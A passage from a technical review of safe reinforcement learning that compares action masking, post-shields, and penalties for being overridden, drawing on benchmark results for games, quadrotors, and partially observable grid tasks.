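where $n$ is the number of actions and $K$ measures how much the earlier updates have suppressed the action. They tested this in Craftax, a game with 43 actions in which the agent gathers materials and explores a dungeon. Without a mask, the probability of descending a staircase when standing on one fell from about 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames. It then stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it was between about 0.5 and 1.

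Masking raised the final return only modestly in Craftax, from 43.9 to 45.6 for the largest type of network and from 26.9 to 30.4 for the simplest. With enough training, the unmasked agents recovered from most of the suppression. The penalized agents in µRTS, where training was much shorter, never recovered to that extent.

These results carry over to safety only in part. An unsafe action can wreck a robot, whereas an invalid action in µRTS only wastes a step. Unlike a mask on invalid actions, a safety mask can also rule out a better policy if it forbids safe actions. The large gains on the bigger maps depended on more than 99 per cent of the choices being invalid, so a robot that has to avoid one direction out of four has much less to gain.

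Zabounidis and colleagues count dangerous actions, such as walking into lava, as invalid. However, their proof assumes that in every state the agent visits, each invalid action is worse than some valid one. This fails if a dangerous shortcut earns more reward on average than any safe route.

### What a masked agent does not learn

The zero in the gradient table also means the agent learns nothing about south in that cell. Suppose training under the mask changes the logits for east and north from 1 and 0 to 1.8 and −0.8. The robot then goes east 93 per cent of the time. But the logit for south is still 2, so without the mask the robot would drive into the lava 53 per cent of the time.

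A neural network uses the same weights for every cell, so updates for other cells may change the logit for south beside the lava. South might become less likely there, or more likely if it was useful elsewhere. The training data contains no evidence that the lava makes south unsafe.

This helps explain the last column of the µRTS table. Without the mask, agents on the largest map selected an invalid square about 150 times per episode, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. They still collected some resources because an invalid selection only wasted a step. If these selections had been moves into lava, the first would have ended the episode.

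To find the cause, Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's internal features in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was invalid. In masked agents, the correlation between the two sets of features was about 0.8 to 1, so the network barely distinguished the two kinds of states.

To remedy this, they also train the network to predict the mask. For each action, an extra output, trained against the true mask, estimates whether the action is valid in the current state. When the true mask is no longer available, the agent uses the predicted one. The training gives more weight to mistakes that would change the agent's behaviour. The table shows average returns in Craftax for three types of network, first with the true mask and then without it.

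| Training | Simple network | Recurrent network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 30.4 / −0.9 | 38.3 / −0.9 | 45.6 / −0.9 |
| Masking with mask prediction | 28.7 / 28.6 | 38.1 / 36.4 | 48.8 / 43.2 |
| No mask | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |

Mask prediction reduced the correlation to about 0.4 and prevented the collapse. But once the true mask was removed, these agents did about as well as agents trained without one.

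A predicted mask is a weak substitute for a shield when safety matters. The classifier that predicts the mask was about 99 per cent accurate, which is enough for a game, but its errors could allow dangerous actions and it does not guarantee safety. It could still serve as a backup if the shield fails.

### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, the agent can't set the probability of each forbidden action to zero one at a time. Krasowski and colleagues instead rescale the whole range of actions to fit the verified set:

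$$\tilde a=(a-\min A)\,\frac{\max A_\varphi-\min A_\varphi}{\max A-\min A}+\min A_\varphi.$$

Suppose a robot can drive at speeds from −1 to 1 metre per second, where negative speeds mean reversing, and the verified speeds are −0.4 to 0.4. The formula becomes $\tilde a=0.4a$, so an output of 0.9 makes the robot drive at 0.36 metres per second. Different outputs always lead to different speeds, so there is no action aliasing, and the slope is 0.4 everywhere. The disadvantage is that the same output produces a different speed whenever the verified range changes.

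Krasowski and colleagues require the full set and the verified set to be boxes with the same centre. If the verified speeds range from −0.8 to 0.4, the largest interval centred on zero is −0.4 to 0.4, so the robot loses a third of its verified range. If they range from 0.2 to 0.6, no interval centred on zero fits. The formula would work for an off-centre box, but then an output of zero would no longer mean the same action in every state.

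Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extend the idea to more general convex sets with three kinds of masks:

- **Ray mask:** moves each action towards the centre of the allowed set along a straight line. If the boundary of the allowed set is half as far away in that direction as the boundary of the full set, the mask halves the action's distance from the centre.
- **Generator mask:** describes the allowed set as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, called generators. The agent chooses the weights, each between −1 and 1. For two rotors, one generator might raise both thrusts together and another might raise one while lowering the other.
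- **Distributional mask:** cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution outside the allowed set and rescales the rest, as in discrete masking.

The ray mask needs no change to the policy gradient, because it never maps two different actions to the same one and doesn't depend on the policy's parameters. With the generator mask, different weights can produce the same action if there are more generators than action dimensions.

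The distributional mask has the same problem as a discrete mask applied only when the agent acts. The correct gradient depends on how the total probability inside the allowed set changes with the policy. Stolz and colleagues treated this total as a constant because the exact calculation was intractable.

A one-dimensional example shows the resulting error. Suppose the policy draws speeds from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the mask cuts it off at 0.4. The average speed is then about 0.35. If the robot drives at 0.38 and does better than expected, the policy should shift towards higher speeds, and the correct factor in the update is

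$$\frac{0.38-0.3475}{0.1^2}\approx 3.3.$$

Without the correction, the algorithm compares 0.38 with the original mean of 0.5. The factor is then −12, so the update lowers the mean instead.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, report that ignoring this correction severely reduces performance. They approximate the missing total using one box inside the allowed set and another around it, because the calculation is easy for boxes. The method can handle a set with gaps, such as the steering actions that pass left or right of a pillar, by covering it with several boxes, but the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions.

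### Experiments with continuous masks

The 2024 paper compared the three masks with ordinary PPO and with random safe replacement on four simulated tasks. In Seeker, a point had to reach a goal behind an obstacle. Two tasks involved stabilizing a quadrotor, one in two dimensions and the other in three. In Walker2D, a two-legged robot had to walk without exceeding a power limit, which was a technical limit rather than a safety one. The table shows mean returns over ten training runs and, in brackets, the training time in hours.

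| Method | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| PPO without a mask | −71.0 (0.05) | −0.80 (1.0) | −1.00 (0.5) | 1 (0.4) |
| Random safe replacement | −60.2 (0.82) | −0.25 (2.8) | −0.68 (1.8) | 235 (0.9) |
| Ray mask | −20.5 (0.87) | −0.26 (3.1) | −0.63 (2.0) | 1,942 (1.0) |
| Generator mask | 18.6 (0.70) | −0.25 (2.5) | −0.68 (1.5) | 1,444 (0.6) |
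| Distributional mask | −13.7 (1.62) | −0.23 (4.1) | −0.66 (3.1) | – (about 60) |

The masks did much better than PPO without a mask, but they did not clearly beat replacement. For both quadrotors, replacement did about as well as masking. In Krasowski and colleagues' own benchmark, which also used a quadrotor, replacement did best on average.

In Seeker, the masks did much better than replacement, but part of the difference came from the test. The agents acted at random during training and deterministically in the test. The replacement agent often reached the goal during training but rarely in the test, so it probably relied on random actions to get past the obstacle.

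Stolz and colleagues suggest that masking outperforms replacement when the set of allowed actions is not too small. Their three safety tasks fit this suggestion, but masking had its largest advantage in Walker2D, which allowed the smallest share of actions. With so few tasks, other differences between them could explain the results.

The Walker2D result for PPO without a mask is also misleading, because exceeding the power limit ended the episode and more than 92 per cent of possible actions exceeded it. With the limit removed, PPO earned 2,178, slightly more than the ray mask, but only 0.05 per cent of its actions would have met the limit.

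### The cost of computing the whole set

Masking requires identifying all or much of the allowed set before the agent chooses, whereas a post-shield that switches to a fallback controller has to check only the proposed action. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a masked agent can't explore properly if the shield has time to verify only one or a few actions. They consider a fallback controller the only feasible option for complex tasks with little time for each decision.

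With discrete actions, the usual method is to check every action in turn. This is quick when the agent can only move in four directions, but not in large games. Huang and Ontañón mention that the game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions. At one millisecond per check, computing a single mask would take about half an hour.

Designers can save time by masking each part of an action separately, as in µRTS, but separate masks can't express every safety rule. Suppose a robot can safely drive south only at low speed but can safely drive fast in any other direction. To prevent it from driving south fast, separate masks would have to forbid either south or high speed altogether. The agent could avoid this by choosing the direction first and then receiving a speed mask for that direction.

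Another solution is to compute the masks in advance. Pranger and Könighofer calculate the risk of every action in every state once, before training, so the shield only has to look up the result at each step. The method still requires all that computation, and their current software can handle only small state spaces.

For most of their continuous tasks, Stolz and colleagues solved an optimization problem at each step to find a large set of actions guaranteed to keep the system safe. This computation accounted for most of the extra training time with the ray and generator masks. Training with these masks took 16 to 19 times as long as ordinary PPO in Seeker, where the simulation is very simple, but only 2.4 to 4.1 times as long for the quadrotors. Random safe replacement took about as long, because it also has to compute the safe set before drawing an action from it.

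In Walker2D, the allowed set was the same in every state, so the researchers didn't have to recompute it. The generator mask took only 1.6 times as long as PPO. The distributional mask took about 170 times as long, because it draws each action by a random walk through the allowed set, and the number of steps in the walk grows with the cube of the number of action dimensions. The 2025 paper saves time by first drawing actions from the original distribution and accepting any that are allowed. It uses the random walk only if a fixed number of attempts fail.

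## Penalizing the agent for being overridden

A masked agent gets no evidence that the actions its mask removes are unsafe, but an agent with a post-shield can get it if the designers subtract a penalty from the reward each time the shield overrides a proposal. While the shield works, this penalty changes only what the agent learns to propose and does not make the executed actions any safer.

### Penalties with and without a shield

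An override penalty is easy to confuse with a penalty for actual violations, which designers often use instead of a shield. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses violation penalties as a baseline. Its baseline agents learn with soft actor-critic, have no shield, and receive the reward

$$r^{\text{pen}} = r - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[s' \notin S],$$

where $S$ is the set of safe states and $\lambda$ is either 1 or 1,000. The penalty applies only once the agent has left the safe set, and nothing stops the agent from leaving.

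The two penalties also arrive at different times. The car from an earlier section is 20 metres from a cliff and can stop in time from any speed up to about 14 metres per second. If it proposes accelerating from 13 to 15, the shield overrides it and the penalty follows at once. Without a shield, the car accelerates, brakes too late and goes over the edge. The last action before the fall was braking, so Q-learning first lowers its estimate for braking at the edge. It may take many more falls before Q-learning lowers its estimate for accelerating.

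If a violation penalty is too small, the agent may get more total reward by having accidents than by avoiding them. If an override penalty is too small, the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions, but the shield still blocks them. A badly chosen override penalty can therefore reduce task reward, but it doesn't make the system less safe.

### Constant penalties and penalties that grow

The simplest override penalty subtracts the same amount $c$ every time. Others grow with the distance between the proposed action $a$ and the executed action $a^\varphi$:

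$$r-c\,\mathbf{1}[a\neq a^\varphi], \qquad r-w\,\|a-a^\varphi\|, \qquad r-w\,\|a-a^\varphi\|^2.$$

Suppose the speed limit beside the lava is 0.4 metres per second. A constant penalty is the same for proposals of 0.41 and 0.9. With $w=1$, the penalties for these proposals are 0.01 and 0.5 using the plain distance, and 0.0001 and 0.25 using the squared distance. If the agent chooses from a list such as north, east and south, there is usually no natural distance between actions, so a constant penalty is the obvious choice.

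*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the plain distance with a weight of 1. Its agent also learns a model of the environment, so the method keeps two kinds of records. It stores the proposed action in the data for improving the policy, because the proposal caused the penalty, and the executed action in the data for the model, because that action moved the robot. If the policy's records paired the penalty with the executed action, the agent would learn to avoid a safe action.

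Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) report in *Safety Filtering While Training* that the squared distance gave the best results in their experiments. Markgraf and colleagues write that agents with growing penalties often do better than agents with constant penalties or none, and cite that paper's hardware tests as confirmation. But those tests compare agents given a squared override penalty with agents trained without a shield and given a constant penalty for violations. They include no constant override penalty, so they don't show whether a squared or constant override penalty is better.

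### When the best policy stays the same

If a policy proposes an unsafe action and the shield executes a safe one instead, another policy could propose that safe action directly. It would visit the same states and earn the same task reward without incurring the penalty. If the shield chooses its replacement at random, at least one possible replacement is worth no less than the average of them all, and the agent can propose that one.

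An agent can therefore avoid every override without losing task reward, so a penalty of any size or form leaves the best achievable return unchanged. The penalty only breaks ties, as in the earlier choice between south and east. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give a short version of this argument, but warn that in practice the penalty's weight affects the learned behaviour and that the agent is not guaranteed to stop proposing unsafe actions.

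The argument holds only if the agent can propose the action the shield would execute. Suppose a robot can choose only 0, 0.5 or 1 metre per second, the limit is 0.8, and the shield reduces a proposal of 1 to 0.8. If the reward equals the speed, proposing 1 earns 0.8 and proposing 0.5 earns 0.5, so any penalty above 0.3 for being overridden makes the robot choose the slower speed. Krasowski and colleagues note that the fallback controller in their experiments may also execute actions that an agent limited to a discrete list of actions cannot choose.

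The agent must also be able to predict when it will be overridden. In the water tank, it can't do this unless it observes how long the valve has been open. Suppose proposing to close the valve is worth 10 on average, including when the shield overrides the proposal, and leaving it open is worth 9.5. If the shield overrides one proposal in five, a penalty of 5 per override lowers the value of proposing to close the valve from 10 to 9, so the agent leaves it open.

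### Keeping a distance from the limit

The argument also fails if the agent cannot propose an action exactly. PPO and soft actor-critic usually draw continuous actions from a normal distribution. Training shifts the mean, but individual proposals scatter around it.

Suppose every action up to 1 is safe, the shield reduces larger proposals to 1, and the reward equals the executed action. Each episode lasts one step. If the proposals have a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected reward with a constant penalty $c$ is

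$$\mathbb{E}[\min(a,1)]-c\,P(a>1).$$

| Mean proposal | Chance of an override | Expected reward | With a penalty of 1 per override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 2% | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Of these three means, 1.0 is best without the penalty and 0.8 is best with it. Among all possible means, the best with the penalty is about 0.75, where the agent earns a task reward of 0.74.

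Without a penalty, the agent does even better by aiming above the limit. When its proposals have a mean of 1.4, the shield overrides 98 per cent of them and the reward is 0.998. The penalty therefore reduces this agent's task reward by about a quarter. The loss remains if the agent stops acting randomly after training, because it then proposes 0.75 every time.

Less noise makes the loss smaller. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the best mean is 0.95. Some versions of PPO can learn to reduce their noise, but soft actor-critic adds a bonus for randomness, so part of its noise may remain.

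The optimum also depends on the form of the penalty. The next table gives it for all three forms, again with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Penalty | Best mean proposal | Chance of an override | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per override | 0.75 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 1 × distance | 1.00 | 50% | 0.92 |
| 1 × squared distance | 1.11 | 71% | 0.96 |

The constant penalty is by far the harshest here, because most proposals exceed the limit by much less than 1. A smaller constant would reduce task reward less, but below about 0.25 the best mean would again lie above the limit. The squared distance barely penalizes small excesses, so it reduces task reward only slightly but leaves the agent heavily dependent on the shield.

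Far from the limit, the constant penalty becomes weaker than the squared-distance penalty. At a mean proposal of 2, the constant penalty changes by only 0.000007 per unit of the mean, compared with 2 for the squared distance, so it does almost nothing to counter action aliasing.

Whether the distance is worth the lost reward depends on the task. If the best safe action is 0.3, the agent gains nothing by going near the limit, so the penalty barely reduces its task reward.

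### The pendulum and quadrotor benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues have made the broadest comparison of override penalties so far. They used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor at a fixed position despite random disturbances. The quadrotor could move and tilt only within a vertical plane.

They tested five algorithms: TD3, soft actor-critic, deep Q-learning, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions. They trained each configuration ten times, with each run lasting 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor. All the shields used the same precomputed set of safe states, so no shield had the advantage of a better model. The penalty was constant, and the reported rewards exclude it.

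No shielded agent violated the safety rule in either task. On the quadrotor, agents that recorded their proposals without a penalty earned more on average with random safe replacement than with projection or masking. Replacement also intervened much less often than projection. The researchers suggest this may be because projection puts the quadrotor at the edge of the safe region, which often leaves few safe actions at the next step, and very few after several unsafe proposals in a row. A random safe action is more likely to lead back to the interior of the region.

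Masking required a different measure of intervention, which compares the size of the safe action set during an episode with its size when the quadrotor hovers at its target, so its intervention rates are not comparable with the others. With TD3, masking had the highest reward of any shielded version, −0.16, but with continuous PPO it scored −0.43, worse than replacement and projection.

The researchers then compared the four learning tuples. For both replacement and projection, recording the proposal with a penalty led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions during training. The table shows how the trained quadrotor agents performed over 30 test episodes. Rewards closer to zero are better. The brackets contain the intervention rate, and the last row is the plain average of the five rows above it.

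| Algorithm | Replacement, no penalty | Replacement, penalty | Projection, no penalty | Projection, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| Deep Q-learning | −0.05 (0%) | −0.06 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.05 (0%) |
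| Soft actor-critic | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| Average | −0.18 (8%) | −0.16 (6%) | −0.24 (37%) | −0.21 (24%) |

With replacement, the penalty helped only PPO, and two of the three off-policy algorithms did slightly worse with it. With projection, the penalty helped every algorithm except continuous PPO. The largest effect was on discrete PPO, where overrides almost disappeared.

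The two tuples that include the executed action did worse overall, mostly because of PPO. Recording only the executed action gave average rewards of −0.25 with replacement and −0.27 with projection, and recording both the proposed and executed actions gave −0.24 in each case. For the three off-policy algorithms with projection, the average was −0.18 when the agent recorded only its proposals, and −0.15 with any of the other three tuples. The penalty therefore worked as well for these algorithms as recording the executed action, with or without the proposal. For PPO, the penalty was the only one of these three options that didn't put executed actions into the policy update.

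A penalty can also help when the shield replaces the agent's action with one from a fallback controller. With discrete PPO, adding the penalty raised the reward from −0.34 to −0.19 and cut the intervention rate from 41 to 1 per cent.

The penalty had little room to improve results on the pendulum. Almost every shielded configuration scored between −0.06 and −0.15, and nearly always needed no interventions in the test. The clear exceptions were PPO agents that used projection and recorded executed actions, which scored −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with discrete ones. The penalty often made results slightly worse. With random replacement, for example, the score fell from −0.07 to −0.09 for TD3 and from −0.08 to −0.10 for soft actor-critic. These differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, but they give no reason to add a penalty when the agent rarely needs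 the shield.

In both tasks, the target is a resting position well inside the safe set. This favours a penalty, because an agent that keeps its distance from the limits loses little reward. Krasowski and colleagues say a constant penalty was enough in their experiments, but other environments may need more careful tuning. They also warn of reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designers did not intend.

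Penalizing overrides can teach a robot to stand still. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching its charger, but early in training it is overridden 20 times on the way. With a penalty of 0.1 per override, the trip earns a total of −1, while standing still earns 0. The best policy would reach the charger without any overrides and earn 1, but a robot that learns to stand still may never find that policy.

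### A grid world where the penalty got in the way

Alshiekh and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In their 15-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit two coloured regions in order while an opponent circled the centre. The robot used tabular Q-learning and earned a reward for completing the round. The shield kept it from hitting the walls or the opponent. Only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path.

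In their 9-by-9 grid, however, the shielded robot that reached the highest reward ranked three actions and received penalties. That grid had bombs but no moving opponent.

According to the argument above, a penalty should leave the best policy unchanged. The noise example does not explain the failure either, because Q-learning calculates its estimates as if the agent will choose the best-looking action next. Random exploration near a danger therefore does not lower the estimates for the cells around it. Either the robots had not finished learning, or one of the argument's other conditions did not hold.

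The opponent is a plausible cause. If the robot's table did not distinguish the opponent's positions, the same move would be safe on some visits and overridden on others, as with the hidden timer in the water tank. The penalty would then lower the average value of a move on the shortest path. This would also explain why the penalty did no harm in the grid without an opponent. However, the paper's formal setting assumes that the robot observes the full state, and if it did, this explanation would not apply.

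The same encounters could explain why a single proposal was not enough. When the opponent blocks the robot's only proposed action, the shield picks a replacement, which may lead away from the goal. A robot that ranks several actions uses its own second choice instead. It also learns faster because it can update up to four actions after one override.

The experiments also differ in when they reward the agent. The quadrotor receives a reward at every step, which can outweigh occasional penalties from the start. Until the grid robot completes a whole round, penalties are its only signal, so it can't learn that any path is worth taking. Chance may also contribute to the different results, since the grid experiment shows one reward curve for each setting, while the benchmark used ten training runs.

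The evidence conflicts less than it seems to, because the tasks differed. The penalty helped where the goal was far from any danger and the agent's state determined which actions were safe, but it did harm in a task where the best path passed a moving danger.

### Training a quadrotor with its shield on

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied the penalty together with two other changes to training. The shield filters the agent's actions during training as well as afterwards, and every training episode starts from a state from which the shield can keep the system safe. They find such a state by drawing random states until the shield's optimization problem has a solution.

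The shield predicts 20 steps ahead and changes each proposed action as little as possible. The agent used PPO to fly a simulated quadrotor along a three-dimensional figure of eight in five seconds. It earned up to 1 per step for staying close to the path, so the highest possible return was 250. The permitted positions covered 5 per cent less than the full extent of the path, so perfect tracking was impossible and the best safe flight ran along the limits. Keeping a distance from the limits therefore lowered the agent's return, unlike in the hovering task.

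The first experiment covered every combination of the three changes, with five training runs per combination and a penalty weight of 1. Filtering the actions removed nearly all violations during training. Safe starting states made learning much faster. The penalty raised the return and made the controls smoother. Using all three changes together produced the highest return.

Smoothness matters because of chattering, in which the agent pushes against a limit, the shield pushes back, and the quadrotor jerks back and forth. The researchers measured smoothness by how quickly the control inputs changed.

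Next they varied the size of the penalty and compared this approach with training without a shield and penalizing violations. The table gives the average returns, excluding penalties. The shield was on during testing except in the third column.

| Training | Return | Return with the shield off | Rate of change of the inputs | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
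| No shield, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| No shield, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No shield, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

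Without the shield, even the best violation penalty left violations in two thirds of the steps, and agents did not learn the task with penalties above 1. The few violations with the shield on occurred because it used soft limits so that its optimization problem would always have a solution.

Among the shielded agents, the return changed little between penalty weights of 0.1 and 10, relative to a standard deviation of about 14. It was lower at 100, as expected if heavily penalized agents keep further from the limits. The weight mattered much more when the shield was off. Agents trained with a weight of 0.1 or 1 could then barely fly the path. Those trained with a weight of 10 or more flew it as well as they did with the shield, but they still broke the limits.

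Training with all three changes took about five times as long per step as ordinary training. Agents with filtered actions and safe starting states passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, but took about twice as much computing time. Needing fewer steps matters more on a real robot, where each step takes time and causes wear.

The researchers also tested the method on a real Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. They trained the agents in simulation, with added noise and varied physics. The quadrotor flew a flat figure of eight twice in 15 seconds. The highest possible return was 375. Each row of the table averages five flights, all with the shield on.

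| Training | Return | Rate of change of the inputs | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No shield, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| All three changes, weight 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

In the hardware test, the best shielded agent's return was 20 per cent higher than that of the agent trained with neither a shield nor a penalty, but only 1.4 per cent higher than that of the agent trained with a violation penalty. The shielded agents' main advantage was fewer violations in training. The test included no agent trained with a shield but without a penalty, so it can't show how much the override penalty contributed.

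The real quadrotor also deviated more from the shield's model than the simulated one did. The largest prediction error the researchers measured was 0.127, but because of outliers they designed the shield for errors up to 0.052 (the average plus three standard deviations), so its guarantee does not cover larger errors.

### Masking, penalizing or both

Masking is the simpler choice when the list of actions is short and the algorithm accepts a mask. It needs no penalty weight, and the agent cannot learn to stand still to avoid penalties. This can matter a lot when most actions are forbidden. In Huang and Ontañón's µRTS experiments, no penalty worked on the larger maps. A post-shield is often the only practical option when actions are continuous or there is time to check only one proposal. Krasowski and colleagues found that replacing the agent's action with one from a fallback controller, combined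 with a penalty, was easy to implement and among the best methods they tried.

Whether to add a penalty to a post-shield depends on the algorithm and the task. The benchmark results support adding one for PPO with replacement and for most algorithms with projection. They support it less for off-policy algorithms with replacement, and for tasks where the best behaviour stays at the limit. In these cases, a small or growing penalty reduces reward less than a large constant one. A penalty is also more useful if the shield may fail or someone may remove it.

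Combining masking with a penalty is hard because a masked agent never triggers an override. Krasowski and colleagues note that penalties for masked agents depend instead on how much the mask removes, or on a separate safety term in the reward. Such a penalty can change the best policy. Suppose that at each step the robot beside the lava loses 0.01 times the share of its moves that the mask forbids. It then loses 0.0025 at every step next to the lava, whichever move it chooses. The penalty adds up to about 0.03 more on the straight route to the charger than on the detour, but without the penalty the straight route earns only 0.02 more. The robot therefore takes the detour, even though it would have been safe on the straight route.

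Designers can avoid this by applying the two methods to different parts of an action. For example, a robot could choose its direction from a masked list and its speed from a continuous range. A shield would reduce excessive speeds, and the robot would receive a penalty for each reduction. The robot could then avoid every penalty by choosing a safe speed.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a softer mask for simulated diabetes treatment. Its shield subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from an unsafe action's logit instead of removing the action. For example, when blood glucose falls below 60 milligrams per decilitre, the shield lowers the logit of every insulin dose above zero. The researchers chose the amount to subtract for each algorithm based on performance on separate validation data.

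Such a mask makes unsafe actions rare but not impossible. In the earlier example with logits of 2 for south, 1 for east and 0 for north, subtracting 5 from the logit for south lowers the probability of driving south into the lava from 66.5 to 1.3 per cent. Over fifteen steps beside the lava, the agent still has an 18 per cent chance of driving in. Subtracting 10 instead reduces the fifteen-step chance to about 0.14 per cent, as long as training does not raise the logit for south to compensate.

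## Measured effects on exploration and training reward

An override penalty changes which actions the agent proposes, but the agent learns about its environment only from executed actions. Two shields that forbid the same actions can therefore produce very different experience if they handle unsafe proposals differently.

### Which actions the agent tries

The robot in the earlier example can drive at any speed from −1 to 1 metre per second, but is safe only between −0.4 and 0.4. It has learned that driving forwards earns reward, and currently proposes every speed from 0 to 1 with equal probability, so 60 per cent of its proposals are unsafe. The table shows how it actually drives.

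| Method | Reversing | Standing still | Forwards, below 0.4 | Exactly 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Fallback controller that stops | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Random safe replacement | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Masking | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With projection, most of the robot's experience is of a single speed on the boundary of the safe set. This helps if 0.4 is the best speed but wastes trials if the best speed is 0.2. The fallback controller also repeats one action, standing still, which keeps the robot where it is. Random replacement spreads the trials over the whole safe set, so the robot often reverses even when it has already found that driving forwards is better. Masking keeps the robot's preferences among the safe speeds, including any mistaken ones. If reversing were the way out of a dead end, the robot would discover this here only with random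 replacement.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to compare such choices, with ten training runs per combination of settings. Run time assurance is another name for shielding. Some agents had to keep a pendulum upright. Others had to dock a spacecraft, in two or three dimensions, under a speed limit that tightens near the target. On the docking tasks, PPO agents with a projecting shield began to succeed earlier. Agents whose shield switched to a backup controller reached a high return with less data.

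The researchers attribute this to duplicated data. A projecting shield keeps making small corrections near the boundary, whereas the backup controller leaves the agent free to explore until the last moment, then takes over. This explanation is plausible, but training curves alone can't confirm it. There were also exceptions. One projecting shield led to no improvement in three dimensions, and one backup-controller shield did badly in two dimensions. Both judged safety by simulating the backup controller. The most reliable combination was a backup controller with a safe set defined in advance.

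### How a shield can speed up learning

An untrained robot that picks one of four moves at random beside the lava has a 1.3 per cent chance ($0.75^{15}$) of making fifteen choices without driving into it. Most of its episodes end before it finds the charger, so its only reward in them is the −1 for touching the lava. A shield leaves it fewer moves to try but lets the episode continue, so the robot has many more chances to find the charger.

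*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* measured these effects in six grid tasks where the agent cannot observe its exact state. In the Obstacle task, the agent starts in an unknown cell of a small maze, moves an uncertain distance at each step, and observes only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. An agent choosing at random hit a trap after about 12 steps without the shield, and reached the exit after about 47 steps with it.

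Early failures can also teach an agent to do nothing. In the Avoid task, the agent has to cross a grid with patrolling robots. It loses 1 at every step and 1,000 if a robot catches it, and the best policy earns 991. The unshielded agent settled in a corner that the robots never reach, where it loses 100 over a full episode.

The shield in these tasks tracks every state the agent might be in and forbids an action if it would be unsafe in any of them. An unshielded agent may take such an action. In one Obstacle episode, an unshielded deep Q-learning agent valued going south at 784 and west at 733, although south was dangerous from some of its possible positions. It went south twice and hit a trap. The shield also forbids moves into dead ends, from which the agent could no longer be sure of reaching its goal, so part of its benefit comes from knowledge of the task as well as of the dangers.

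The main experiments trained agents for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. The unshielded agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 episodes (63 per cent) across the six tasks. The shielded agent never broke it and usually learned faster. Deep Q-learning, double deep Q-learning, PPO and soft actor-critic gave broadly similar results, although the two Q-learning methods still had trouble finding the best policy with a shield.

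In the Obstacle task, an unshielded agent received its observations, its possible positions and the list of actions the shield would have allowed. It still did far worse than a shielded agent that received only the observations, so information alone could not replace the better experience gained by acting under the shield. But when the agents could observe the full state, REINFORCE quickly found the best policy in all six tasks even without a shield. The large gains from shielding therefore depend on the tasks being hard to learn, with rare rewards and hidden states.

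### Dividing a shield into parts

The number of possible sets of positions grows exponentially with the number of states, so a shield that tracks them soon requires too much computation. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the task into regions and compute a smaller sub-shield for each. The agent may take an action only if every sub-shield that covers one of its possible positions allows it.

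The tests covered four of the same tasks, at several sizes. For a version of Obstacle with 401 states, computing a single shield exceeded the 100,000-second time limit, while computing the sub-shields took 1,605 seconds. On the smallest version, with 37 states, the single shield took 1 second and the sub-shields took 2. The table shows how often the agents completed their tasks.

| Shield | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training |
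|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 40% |
| Single shield | 90% | 95% |
| Sub-shields | 75% | 95% |

Neither shielded agent violated the safety rule. In the small tasks, agents with sub-shields needed somewhat more training than agents with a single shield. In the tasks too large for a single shield, agents with sub-shields clearly outperformed unshielded agents. Starting episodes in every region, not just at the usual starting points, reduced training from 3,500 episodes to about 2,000.

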